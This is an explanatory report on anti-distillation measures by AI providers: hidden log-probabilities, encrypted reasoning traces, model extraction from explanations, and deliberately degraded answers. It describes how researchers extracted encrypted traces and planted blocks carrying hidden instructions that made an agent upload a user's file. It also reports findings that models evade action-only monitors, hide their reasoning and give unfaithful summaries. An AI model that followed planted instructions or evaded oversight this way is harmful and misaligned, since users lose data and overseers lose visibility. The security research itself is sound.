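The entry for OpenAI is based on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless reasoning is off. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no setting to turn reasoning off. Support was inconsistent even before GPT-6. Developers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, found that some requests that worked on GPT-5.1 caused errors on later versions.

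Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud service, but soon withdrew them from newer models. At the introduction, Dong (2025) told developers in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that the feature had stopped working overnight. On Google's forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply was that the API was working as intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer return log-probabilities, with no reason given.

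Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide for developers switching from OpenAI, states that the API ignores requests for log-probabilities and logit bias. Newer Claude models also reject temperatures below 1, so customers can no longer make the model pick the most likely token every time.

Developers may have motives besides preventing copying for withholding log-probabilities. Once a reasoning model has settled on an answer in its trace, it will probably repeat that answer with near certainty, so the log-probabilities of the final words are a weaker indication of whether the answer is right. That would make them less useful, but it doesn't explain why customers shouldn't be able to request them.

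### Confidence and memorised text

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a probability of 80 per cent are right about 80 per cent of the time. An insurer could let such a model sort claims and pass to its staff every claim where the model's probability for its answer is below 80 per cent. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asks what else they could use to score confidence.

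One substitute is to ask the same question many times. If a model labels a claim as fraud in 50 of 100 attempts, the true rate at which it applies that label is probably between 40 and 60 per cent. This costs a hundred times as much as asking once. Repeated asking has an advantage with reasoning models, because each attempt includes a new trace and the count shows how often different traces lead to the same answer.

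Repetition works less well for finding memorised text. Suppose a novelist suspects that a company trained its model on her book. With log-probabilities for the words of a prompt, she could submit a page and see the probability the model assigned to each word. If the probabilities were far higher than those for a similar unpublished page, the model was probably trained on hers. OpenAI's API once allowed this when users combined log-probabilities with an option called echo, which returned the prompt. Carlini and colleagues report that the company stopped allowing this combination in 2023.

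The novelist can still give the model the start of a passage and see whether it continues word for word. But if the model gives each correct token a probability of 90 per cent, it will reproduce a 50-token passage only about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ is roughly 0.005). At a temperature of 0, it would reproduce the passage on the first attempt, because the correct token is always the most likely one, but newer Claude models do not allow that setting.

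The same test can reveal whether a private medical letter was in the training data, so withholding scores protects some people as well as companies. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that even the 20 highest logits allowed a classifier to predict, better than chance, details that a query had not asked about.

### Explanations that give away the model

Someone who is refused a loan may want to know why. A common way to explain the decision is to give the gradient, which lists how much the output would change if each input feature increased slightly. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, showed that gradients also let the recipient reconstruct the model.

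Consider a lender that computes a credit score as 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × years in the same job. The gradient is (2, −3, 1) for every applicant, because an extra unit of debt always costs three points, and these numbers are the entire model. One explanation is enough to copy it. An attacker who saw only scores would need three queries, for example one imaginary applicant with an income of 1 and nothing else, one with only a debt of 1 and one with only a year in the job. The number of score queries grows with the number of features. For a simple model that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels, the team needed 784 score queries but only one gradient. (That model turns its sum into a probability, so the attacker also needs one ordinary score to undo the conversion.)

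The team extended the attack to networks with one layer of hidden units, each of which outputs zero until its weighted input becomes positive. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient stays the same. The attacker therefore moves the input along a line and narrows down where the gradient changes. If it changes from (2, −3) to (5, 1), the difference, (3, 4), gives the weights of the unit that switched, apart from their sign and a scaling factor, which the attack also accounts for. With h hidden units, the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to h log h, regardless of the number of input features. If the model returns only scores, the number of queries also grows with the number of features.

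For larger models, the team trained a copy to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs. Copying a small image network for digits with 95 per cent accuracy took 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. For two bigger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do, made almost no difference.

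Other kinds of explanation also reveal information about the model. A counterfactual explanation shows an applicant what would have changed the decision, such as €2,000 less debt. This gives an attacker a point close to the line between approval and refusal. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) analyses how to rebuild a model from such points. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks through explanations, describes MEGEX, an attack that uses gradient explanations directly instead of estimating gradients from many predictions, as earlier attacks had to.

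These results matter most for simple models that make decisions about people. A limit of one explanation per applicant would slow down someone copying ResNet-18, but it would not protect the lender's formula. Keeping the formula secret has some value for the public, because fraudsters can cheat a model more easily when they know how it works. But secrecy also makes it harder for an applicant to show that the lender used a wrong figure or penalised something irrelevant. The EU's highest court has ruled on this conflict between explanation and trade secrecy. The lender could tell the applicant that debt was the main reason and income the second, without giving the weights. She could then check whether her debt was recorded correctly, but not whether the formula treats debt fairly.

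### Keeping part of the access

Log-probabilities help with distillation as well as with measuring a model's width. A student model that sees "Paris" at 94 per cent and "Lyon" at 5 learns more from one example than one that sees only "Paris". This is a better reason to withhold them than keeping one layer secret. But the Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude collected tens of millions of exchanges from it, though its API gave them no log-probabilities. Withholding the numbers may have made the copying less efficient, but it did not prevent it.

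Rounding would still give honest customers much of what they need. The insurer can work with whole percentage points, while the rank calculation requires many digits. Carlini and colleagues discuss a related idea, adding noise, and caution that it could make models less useful. Rounding would also weaken the check for quantised models, because that check depends on small differences.

A provider could instead limit how many queries with logit bias a customer may send for any one prompt. But attackers can spread their queries over many accounts, so the provider would have to compare queries across all its customers. That would create a privacy risk for people who have done nothing wrong.

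Another option is to give log-probabilities only to vetted evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* includes them in its middle level of access, which it considers suitable for models significantly more capable than their predecessors. Log-probabilities make test results less variable because an evaluator can read off the probability of each option on a multiple-choice question instead of asking repeatedly and counting the answers. The paper acknowledges that evaluators could also use log-probabilities to work out a model's width, and suggests controlled interfaces and non-disclosure agreements.

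Evaluators without such access can sometimes make up for the lack with more queries. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors and varied what each could see. Extra queries and computing power helped more than extra access when the auditors had to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. But access was decisive when they had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response or its response to some other input.

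Vetted access is least useful for checking which model ordinary customers receive, because a dishonest provider can serve the real model to an evaluator it recognises and one that is cheaper to run to everybody else. To detect the substitution, someone has to test the service through an ordinary account, where log-probabilities are now usually unavailable.

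## Hiding the model's reasoning

A reasoning trace can show how a model reached its whole answer, so it is more useful than log-probabilities both to customers and to anyone who wants to copy the model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now show customers at most a summary of the trace, and give them an encrypted copy that they store but cannot read. In July 2026 researchers found a way to read these copies. Some contained passwords that their owners had unknowingly published.

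### From full traces to encrypted ones

OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, from the start. In its September 2024 announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the company gave three reasons: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. A developer can search the reasoning for signs that a model is manipulating a user, for example, but only if training hasn't taught the model to leave them out. OpenAI therefore didn't want to train the model to follow its content rules in its reasoning, and it didn't want customers to read reasoning that might break those rules. It admitted that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages, and to make up for some of them, it showed a summary and taught the model to repeat useful ideas from the reasoning in its answer.

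Google at first let users read Gemini's reasoning traces, and some prominent early research on reasoning relied on them. Google soon hid the traces, and Lambert suggests in Interconnects that it probably feared distillation. He also recalls that, around the time DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused it of using tricks to extract hidden traces from OpenAI's API.

Anthropic withdrew its traces in stages, which Anthropic documented in 2025 and Anthropic's *Thinking*, its current guide for developers, brings up to date.

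| Claude models | What the API shows of the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | The full trace |
| Claude 4 to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | A summary, with more detail in the first few lines |
| Opus 4.7 and later models | Nothing, unless the customer asks for a summary |

When Claude 4 came out, customers who needed the full text of its reasoning could still ask Anthropic's sales team for it. According to the current guide, no setting returns the raw reasoning.

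The Frontier Model Forum counts the copying of traces among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation. Suppose a student model is learning to find the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462. The answer, 21, is little help with other pairs, but a trace also contains the method: 1,071 is twice 462 plus 147, 462 is three times 147 plus 21, and 147 is exactly seven times 21. A student that learns to predict this text word by word is trained on the method as well as the answer. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, students learned more from exact traces than from summaries. Hiding traces therefore helps the public only to the extent that slowing distillation does.

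### How the current design works

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why a login test fails after an hour. With Claude, the exchange goes like this:

1. The programmer's software sends the request, together with a system prompt (standing instructions for the model) and a list of tools the model may use, such as one that edits files.
2. The model writes its trace on the developer's servers.
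3. If the programmer has asked for a summary, a different model writes one.
4. The server encrypts the full trace and sends it back as a block of unreadable characters, with the summary or an empty field beside it. The answer follows, or a request to use one of the tools.
5. The programmer's software runs the tool. It then sends the result to the API with the whole conversation so far, including the unchanged block.
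6. The server checks that nobody has altered the block, decrypts it and adds the trace to the text the model reads. The model continues from there.

Without the block, a model that had paused to open a file would have to redo the reasoning that led it to open the file. The developer could store the trace on its own servers instead, but APIs don't always keep a conversation open between requests, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), and some customers use a mode in which the provider retains nothing. Their software has to store the conversation, including the reasoning, and send it back. This design saves the developer storage and suits customers who want to leave no data behind, but it gives the secret text to the people who are not supposed to read it.

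Anthropic also bills customers for every token of the trace at the output rate, whether or not it shows them a summary.

### Blocks that worked for anyone

Green also found that blocks worked outside the conversation that produced them. He told the providers in May 2026, and by his account they did not acknowledge any security implications. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) showed that the implications were serious.

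The team tested Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early July. Each company appeared to encrypt reasoning with a single key for all its customers, so an encrypted block from one account also worked in another. Many blocks also worked with other models from the same company. Encryption hides the reasoning from people but not from the model, which has to read the decrypted text to continue. The reasoning therefore stays secret only while the model refuses to repeat it. The strongest models were thoroughly trained to refuse, but some cheaper models were trained less, and the researchers could get them to write out a stronger model's reasoning. Claude Fable 5 was an exception because no other Claude model could read its blocks.

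The team did not have the original traces, so they could not confirm that every recovered word was right. But on 120 programming problems, they usually recovered close to the number of tokens the API had reported.

Developers often publish logs of their agents' work so that others can reproduce it. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 logged sessions from the websites GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks. The blocks contained 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Some of the personal information belonged to fictional people in test scenarios, but sessions from real users alone contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. About one session in twenty leaked sensitive information.

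The people who published the logs could not read the blocks, so they could not check them. But most could have found the same secrets elsewhere in the log, since only 64 of the 704 sensitive items in the hidden reasoning of real users' sessions were entirely missing from the visible text. Those 64 may have come from the model's memory of other conversations, or users may have deleted them from the visible text before publishing. Leaks also recurred when users asked an agent to remove private data from a session, because the model would list in its hidden reasoning everything it had to remove.

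Here, protecting the model clearly conflicted with protecting its users. The encryption was meant to stop copying, which did these users little good, and it kept them from inspecting their own data before sharing it. They could have deleted the encrypted blocks, but only if they had known there was a reason to.

Unreadable blocks can also carry an attacker's instructions. Someone who continues a published session may pass a planted block to the model, which treats it as its own earlier reasoning. In one of the team's tests, a user asked for a script to add a closing slide to a presentation. The script also uploaded the file to an attacker's server, and nothing in the visible conversation would have warned the user.

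Panfilov and colleagues informed the three companies, Microsoft and Hugging Face before publishing, and could not repeat the attack afterwards. By then other people had also been extracting traces. According to OpenAI, the campaign it linked in part to Moonshot began in the first week of July, which was more than a month after Green's warning. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that a design that hides users' data from them but lets strangers extract it "provides neither privacy nor security".

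### Tying the reasoning to the conversation

Anthropic now ties each reasoning block to the conversation that produced it. Its help article *Preserved thinking* explains that people had edited the text before a block to make Claude print its reasoning. The API therefore checks that the system prompt, tools and all earlier messages are the same as when Claude wrote the block.

Legitimate software also edits conversations. Suppose the programmer's agent has read a 50-page error log, and the software replaces the log with a short summary to save space. The reasoning that followed the log no longer matches the conversation, so the API returns an error. The programmer can instead have the API drop the affected reasoning blocks and report which ones it dropped. The agent then continues without that reasoning, which can use many more tokens.

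The check applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation there. People who use Claude.ai or Claude Code don't have to change anything, but those who build their own software may have to. Anthropic's developer guide, which has the same title as the help article, *Preserved thinking*, covers most of the cases in the table.

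| What the software used to do | What it has to do now |
|---|---|
| Shorten old messages so that a long conversation fits | Use Anthropic's own tool for this, still in beta, or lose reasoning |
| Add or remove tools partway through | Use a new feature, also in beta, that leaves earlier text unchanged |
| Insert reminders into earlier messages | Add them at the end of the conversation |
| Delete a password from the history | Also delete every block of reasoning after the password first appears |
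| Switch to another model | Send the full history, and accept that some models cannot read others' blocks |

The changes make these developers more dependent on Anthropic, because its tool for shortening conversations replaces software they controlled. The rule about passwords closes the gap that exposed people's secrets, but if a password appears near the start of a long task, removing it safely means discarding nearly all of the agent's reasoning.

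Switching models has also become harder. Only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read each other's reasoning, so a customer who moves a conversation from either of them to a cheaper model loses access to the earlier reasoning. The API keeps the reasoning blocks valid, so switching back restores access.

On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a block also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. This protects Anthropic because distillers can no longer move the blocks they have collected to new accounts after a ban. It also protects customers, because a stranger who finds a published log cannot use their own account to recover the secrets in it.

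OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post from November 2026, describes a combination of defences. O'Shei reports that if a user or agent edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API drops the reasoning that came after it. Classifiers also check what the model sends to outside tools, since it could otherwise copy its reasoning into a search query. In OpenAI's internal tests, which covered only the attacks it thought to try, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

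Panfilov and colleagues suggest two other designs. The developer could keep the traces on its servers and give customers only a random reference number. That would leave nothing to decode in a published log, but it would take up storage and would not suit customers who want the provider to retain nothing. Or the developer could delete each trace once the model has answered, as some Qwen models allow. The model would then start each turn without its earlier reasoning. All these fixes keep strangers from reading a customer's traces but still leave the customer unable to read them.

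### What customers and researchers lose

Suppose a company tells an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent deletes a folder of unpaid invoices. The record of its actions shows the deletion but not the reason. Its reasoning trace might show that it misread the folder's date, or that it noticed a rule against deleting invoices and went ahead anyway. Clearer folder names might prevent another accident if the agent misread the date, but if it ignored the rule, the company should stop letting it delete files.

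A trace can also give a warning in time, because the model usually writes it before acting. The company's software could scan each trace for words like "delete" and "invoice" and pause the agent until an employee had checked it. O'Shei argues that a trace is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, and that hiding it lets the process run longer before anyone notices. He offers no measurements and concedes that traces are not always reliable. But a warning system that misses some problems is still worth having, provided the company doesn't treat the absence of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong.

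Billing is also harder to check. A customer who receives a 200-token answer and a bill for 5,000 tokens cannot read the other 4,800, and the summary doesn't help because its length is unrelated to the charge. The traces that Panfilov and colleagues recovered closely matched the reported token counts, which suggests that the companies counted honestly, at least for those problems. But that match was also their main evidence that they had recovered the traces correctly, so it cannot fully settle whether the counts or the traces were accurate. Since the repairs, outsiders can no longer make even this comparison.

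Researchers lose a way to study how models go wrong. In one recovered trace, Claude Opus 4.8 recognised a mathematics competition problem and stated the answer before trying to solve it. The summary from Anthropic's API described an orderly calculation and did not mention that the model already had an answer. Anyone using the problem to measure mathematical ability would want to know that the model might have remembered the solution. Panfilov and colleagues found many unfaithful summaries like this but did not measure how common they were.

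Hidden traces also make accusations of copying harder to check. The researchers gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 the opening words of a Claude trace and let it continue. Kimi's answers became more like Claude's, and some matched almost word for word. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and the resemblance doesn't prove that Moonshot trained on Claude's reasoning. But outsiders could examine this evidence, unlike the accusers' usage records.

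Researchers can still read complete traces from open-weight models. Those traces can show how such models reason in general, but not why Claude deleted a particular folder.

### Reasons to keep traces hidden

A trace can contain information that the answer rightly leaves out. In another of the team's experiments, Opus 4.8 considered which cars are easy to steal, then gave a harmless answer containing only advice to manufacturers. But the trace listed weaknesses that a thief could use. Companies train models to keep dangerous information out of answers, but not necessarily out of the reasoning, where a model may need it to recognise what a request is about. A trace with similar details about a pathogen could be very dangerous.

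Dangerous content in a model's reasoning is a good reason to withhold some passages, but a weaker reason to hide everything. Anthropic's API already has a separate type of block for reasoning that the company has redacted for safety. A developer could similarly remove dangerous passages and show the rest. A filter would miss some of them, and determined people would look for what it missed. Showing the rest might therefore still be too risky in fields such as virology or hacking, though few traces about routine subjects such as invoices would pose that risk.

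OpenAI made a more general argument about monitoring in 2024. If customers could read the traces, some would complain about odd or offensive passages, and the company would be tempted to train the model to write more agreeable ones. The model might then keep making the same bad decisions but give better-sounding reasons for them, which would make those decisions harder for the developer to detect by monitoring the traces. Panfilov and colleagues also accept that training on the content of traces could make them less useful for monitoring.

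However, showing a trace and training on it are separate decisions. A company can publish traces and leave them out of training, though customers would have to trust it to do so. Hiding traces doesn't guarantee that they stay out of training either. Panfilov and colleagues cite a May 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog about what happened after the company accidentally graded traces during training.

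A summary still gives customers part of what they need. Anthropic's guide shows a progress update for the failing login test, in which the model reports that the program never renews an expired token and names the file it is about to edit. A programmer who knows that is the wrong file can stop the agent before it makes the change. Summaries can also be easier to read than the original traces. Some recovered GPT-5 traces consisted of clipped phrases with words missing, from which most customers would learn little. But a tidy summary of such a trace would hide how confused it was, and customers can't tell good summaries from misleading ones without seeing the trace.

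Developers can let selected evaluators see more than customers do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation by AISI of the model's monitorability, or how well someone watching the model can detect misbehaviour. Such tests can uncover general weaknesses, but an evaluator never sees the session in which a particular company's agent deleted the company's invoices. Panfilov and colleagues argue that, leaving commercial concerns aside, many users reading traces would provide better oversight than a few safety researchers. As a compromise, they suggest that developers could eventually stop encrypting the traces of older models. That would harm developers less than opening up their newest models, but it could still help competitors, since Zhipu, for example, also made use of an older Claude model.

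### When models don't write their reasoning down

All these arguments depend on traces containing the reasoning that matters. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning in a trace. The models have also become better at controlling what their traces reveal when asked to.

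If models keep doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, customers will lose less when developers hide traces. A model might work out that a deletion breaks a rule without recording that, and a customer who read the trace would find nothing wrong. Traces would still expose some mistakes, but a clean trace would be weaker evidence that the model had followed the rules. The commercial reason for secrecy should also weaken, because a student model cannot imitate steps that the teacher model never wrote down.

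For now, AISI's other findings suggest that customers lose something when a model's reasoning is hidden. The institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), and recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. Most customers similarly see only what an agent does and, at best, a summary of its reasoning. AISI says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, so customers who cannot read it depend on the developer to watch for problems.

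That becomes a problem after an accident if the customer has asked the developer to retain nothing. The encrypted block on the customer's computer may then be the only full record of what the model wrote before it deleted the invoices. A developer could offer to decrypt such blocks for their owner when something has gone wrong. The customer could then find out what had happened, and a few traces a year from a verified customer would be of little use to a distiller, who needs many thousands.

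## What resistance to copying costs in useful answers

When a developer hides a model's reasoning, someone copying the model can still collect its answers. A bookkeeper who asks why a spreadsheet formula returns an error needs the cause and a corrected formula. Someone training a student model can save the same question and answer as an example, and a clear explanation makes the answer more useful to both of them. Distillation copies the link between questions and answers, which is also what customers pay for. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) calls this a dual-use dilemma.

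Honest customers also train models on the answers they get. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* gives the example of olmOCR, a small model that turns PDF files into clean text. A developer can build this kind of model by having a larger commercial model produce the first batch of training examples. A defence that made answers useless for training would prevent this too. Researchers have nevertheless looked for ways to alter answers so that people can still use them but models trained on them learn less.

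### How much a defence hurts copies and customers

Jiang judges each defence by two measures. Distillation effectiveness is the score of a student trained on the defended answers, divided by the score of a student trained on ordinary ones. A value of 1 means the defence does nothing to hinder copying. Distillation cost is the share of its score that the teacher loses when the defence is on. Despite the name, this loss falls on customers, who get the worse answers. A good defence has low values for both.

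The teacher was Qwen3-14B and the student was the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both open models from Alibaba. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests. Jiang applied nine defences to the same set of answers and trained a new student on each altered set. Three had another model paraphrase the answers, each allowing more freedom than the last. Three replaced some answers with deliberately wrong ones. The other three removed the working or cut answers off at a maximum length.

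The students then took three tests. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, HumanEval+ has 164 Python programming tasks, and MT-Bench has 80 conversations that another model scores out of 10.

Removing the working had by far the largest effect. On MATH-500, the student's score fell from 67.8 to 31.4 per cent, so distillation effectiveness was 31.4 / 67.8, or about 0.46. The teacher's own score fell from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent, so distillation cost was 1 − 12.6 / 78.4, or about 0.84. The last two columns of the table average these measures over all three tests.

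| Defence | Student's maths score (%) | Student's coding score (%) | Distillation effectiveness | Distillation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Light paraphrasing | 66.0 | 92.7 | 0.990 | 0.030 |
| Medium paraphrasing | 63.4 | 90.9 | 0.978 | 0.034 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 1.012 | 0.070 |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6 | 91.5 | 0.979 | 0.017 |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6 | 89.0 | 0.962 | 0.052 |
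| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 0.980 | 0.098 |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 0.811 | 0.311 |
| At most 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 0.986 | 0.046 |
| At most 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 0.985 | 0.014 |

Paraphrasing did more harm than good. The student trained on the most heavily paraphrased answers did slightly better at maths than the one trained on the original answers. The paraphraser also broke some of the programs it rewrote, which lowered the teacher's coding score for customers by 9 to 12 per cent.

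Removing the working from the teacher's answers did nothing to protect its coding ability from being copied. Jiang suggests that a program contains its own logic, so a student can learn the method from the code alone. Another possible reason is that the student could already program well. If it had little left to learn from the teacher, no defence could have reduced its gains by much. Jiang's results can't confirm this, because distillation effectiveness compares two trained students and the table gives no score for the student before training.

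The figure of 0.84 also needs careful interpretation. As Jiang describes it, the defence removes the working after the teacher has solved the problem, which should leave a correct result correct. The fall to 12.6 per cent suggests that the procedure also lost or damaged many of the results, which would have made the answers bad training material too. Commercial reasoning models, by contrast, reason first and then give the customer a complete answer, so hiding the reasoning removes one way to check the answer but need not make it wrong.

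Jiang tested only one pair of models, and a student model may learn more easily from a teacher in the same family, so pairs from different families might be easier to defend. On the other hand, the copier in these tests asked each question only once and trained on whatever came back, and a more determined copier might be harder to stop.

### Giving wrong answers on purpose

When Jiang made 30 per cent of the answers wrong, the teacher's maths score fell by almost a quarter, while the student's fell by less than 2 per cent. The teacher had been told to solve each of these problems but end with a false result, so its wrong answers looked like its usual work. A more careful copier could do even better by checking answers with a solver or test cases and discarding the wrong ones. Many customers can't check answers this way, because they asked the question to find out the answer.

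A nurse might use such a service to convert a prescribed dose into a drip rate. She may know that models make mistakes, but developers try to prevent those. Here the developer has the right answer and deliberately sends a convincing wrong one. It can't label the false answers for her without also telling copiers which ones to discard. A general warning that some answers are deliberately false would be more honest, but she would then have to check every drip rate herself, leaving her little reason to use the service.

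The developer could reply that a copied model without safeguards might do far more damage than an occasional wrong answer, which could be true if the model has dangerous abilities. But that justifies giving wrong answers only if they prevent copying, and in Jiang's tests they hardly did. The developer would also have to show that no less harmful defense would work. If it refuses a suspicious request, for example, the nurse at least knows she has no answer and can look elsewhere.

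A developer can more easily defend giving wrong answers only to accounts it has identified as copiers, since they have broken the terms they agreed to. But those accounts may also carry innocent people's requests. Anthropic reported in February that networks reselling access to Claude mix distillation with unrelated customers' requests to avoid detection. Moonshot also passed its own customers' questions on to Claude. Some of the wrong answers would therefore reach people who didn't know they were using Claude. External evaluators who send thousands of similar test questions could also be mistaken for copiers, and they would then measure the planted errors instead of the model's own.

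Anthropic says in its February post that it is developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for copying "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers", but it doesn't propose giving false answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes one measure revealed by a leak of Claude Code's source code. Anthropic's API silently adds definitions of made-up tools to the instructions in some Claude Code sessions, so anyone who records these sessions to train a student model also collects the fake definitions. This deceives honest users too, but a decoy tool does them much less harm than a false drip rate, provided the model doesn't try to use the tool.

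### Changing the choice of words

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a subtler method. Before the teacher writes each token, a small model standing in for the student helps estimate how much each possible token would harm a student that trained on it. The teacher then picks the more harmful tokens more often than it otherwise would. At a low setting, it might write "then" instead of its usual "so", and a reader wouldn't notice. At a high setting, it often picks words it had given a low probability, and it makes mistakes in its calculations.

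In the original tests on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the student lost about 40 per cent of its accuracy when the teacher lost 20 per cent. That looks much better than any result in Jiang's table, but it again depended on the copier asking each question once and training on the raw replies.

Libon and colleagues argue that judging whether a defence works requires a stated threat model, a description of what the attacker can do. Theirs specifies how many queries the copier can send, how many different questions it has, and which API features it can use. They repeated the original experiment with the same models and 5,231 questions, and varied the copier's efforts and resources.

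- Simple clean-up of the collected replies, without any extra queries, recovered much of the accuracy the student had lost.
- With twice as many queries as questions, the copier got a student almost as good as an undefended one at the three mildest settings.
- When the copier could also write the first word of each reply, a large enough number of queries restored nearly all the accuracy, even at the strongest setting that left the teacher at least 70 per cent accurate.

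The developer can't simply limit queries, because the more its defence spoils the answers, the more queries honest customers need. A student who gets a wrong answer while checking her homework will ask again. The developer has to allow these extra queries, and a copier can use them too. Libon and colleagues therefore gave the copier as many queries as an honest user would need, on average, to get correct answers. At the defence's stronger settings, that was enough for a nearly complete recovery.

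Developers also lose something useful when a company withdraws an API feature. Some made Claude's answers more consistent by writing the start of its reply themselves, an option Anthropic has not offered since Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Libon and colleagues take this as a sign that providers see such features as a security matter, though a company can have other reasons for dropping one.

They also warn that a weak defence can be worse than none. Companies and lawmakers may rely on it and stop looking for something better. Meanwhile, customers would keep getting worse answers even after copiers had found a way round the defence.

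Rewriting the teacher's reasoning traces might avoid the loss of accuracy. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) change the traces to make them less useful for training while trying to keep the answers correct. But according to Libon and colleagues, researchers have tested this defence only on a copier who asks once and does no clean-up. Rewriting also has a drawback that accuracy scores don't measure. A customer who reads a rewritten trace to find out why an agent deleted some invoices is no longer reading what the model wrote.

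### What further training restores

Most tests of these defences measure the student as soon as distillation ends. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a serious copier would go on to reinforcement learning, using the student's own attempts at problems. In their experiments, students trained both ways did better than students trained only one way.

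Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, using a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters and a student with half a billion. The teacher lost 10, 30 and 86 per cent of its performance, and the student was worse immediately after distillation. Reinforcement learning then brought the students from the low and middle settings almost level with one whose teacher had no defence, and they did better than one that had skipped distillation. The high setting did lasting damage to the student, but only because the teacher had become so bad. The researchers think even a 10 per cent loss would probably deter developers from using the defence.

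The two kinds of training have different effects, which helps to explain the recovery. In these experiments, distillation did most to increase the number of problems a student could solve at least once in many attempts, while reinforcement learning made its successes more reliable. A student that solves a problem in only 5 per cent of its attempts will usually fail it on an ordinary test. But in 64 independent attempts it has a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁴), and reinforcement learning can build on that success. A defence can therefore lower the student's test score sharply and still leave the copier with most of the benefit.

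The team also tested a defence that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already use, which is to show customers summaries of a model's reasoning. A weak model expanded each summary into an approximate reasoning trace, and the researchers trained a Llama student with 3 billion parameters on the results. The invented traces didn't have to match the originals, as long as they taught the student something similar. In the first experiment the teacher was an open Qwen model, so the team could compare these traces with the real ones. Immediately after distillation, the student did worse than one trained on full traces, but after reinforcement learning there was essentially no gap on the two harder sets of maths problems.

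The results were similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The team got these models' full traces with a variant of the extraction method that Panfilov and colleagues had reported to the companies. It also tried summaries from Gemini Flash 3.6, but Google had already fixed the leak, so the team had no full traces to compare them with.

These experiments covered only mathematics, and the students were far smaller than the models a rival laboratory would train. On the easier GSM8K benchmark, students trained on expanded summaries sometimes lost more of their earlier ability than those trained on full traces. Even so, the results cast doubt on how much protection customers get in return for losing the full traces.

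### Why the companies report better results

In Anthropic's own tests, according to 许, a student trained on the full reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. Training on summarised reasoning gave a score of 71.8 per cent. With summaries as the defence, distillation effectiveness was therefore 71.8 / 80.4, or about 0.89. The copier would keep nearly nine tenths of the score, but the gap of 8.6 percentage points is still worth having. OpenAI's students also did better with exact traces in coding and defensive security work, and that advantage remained after "lightweight" reinforcement learning, O’Shei reports.

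These results may differ from those of Javaheri and colleagues partly because the tasks were different. Fixing a large program can involve choosing which files to open and abandoning several failed ideas, and a summary of that work may leave out more than a summary of a maths solution would. The student models also differed. A model that scores 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified is much more capable than one with 3 billion parameters, and might make better use of the detail in a full trace.

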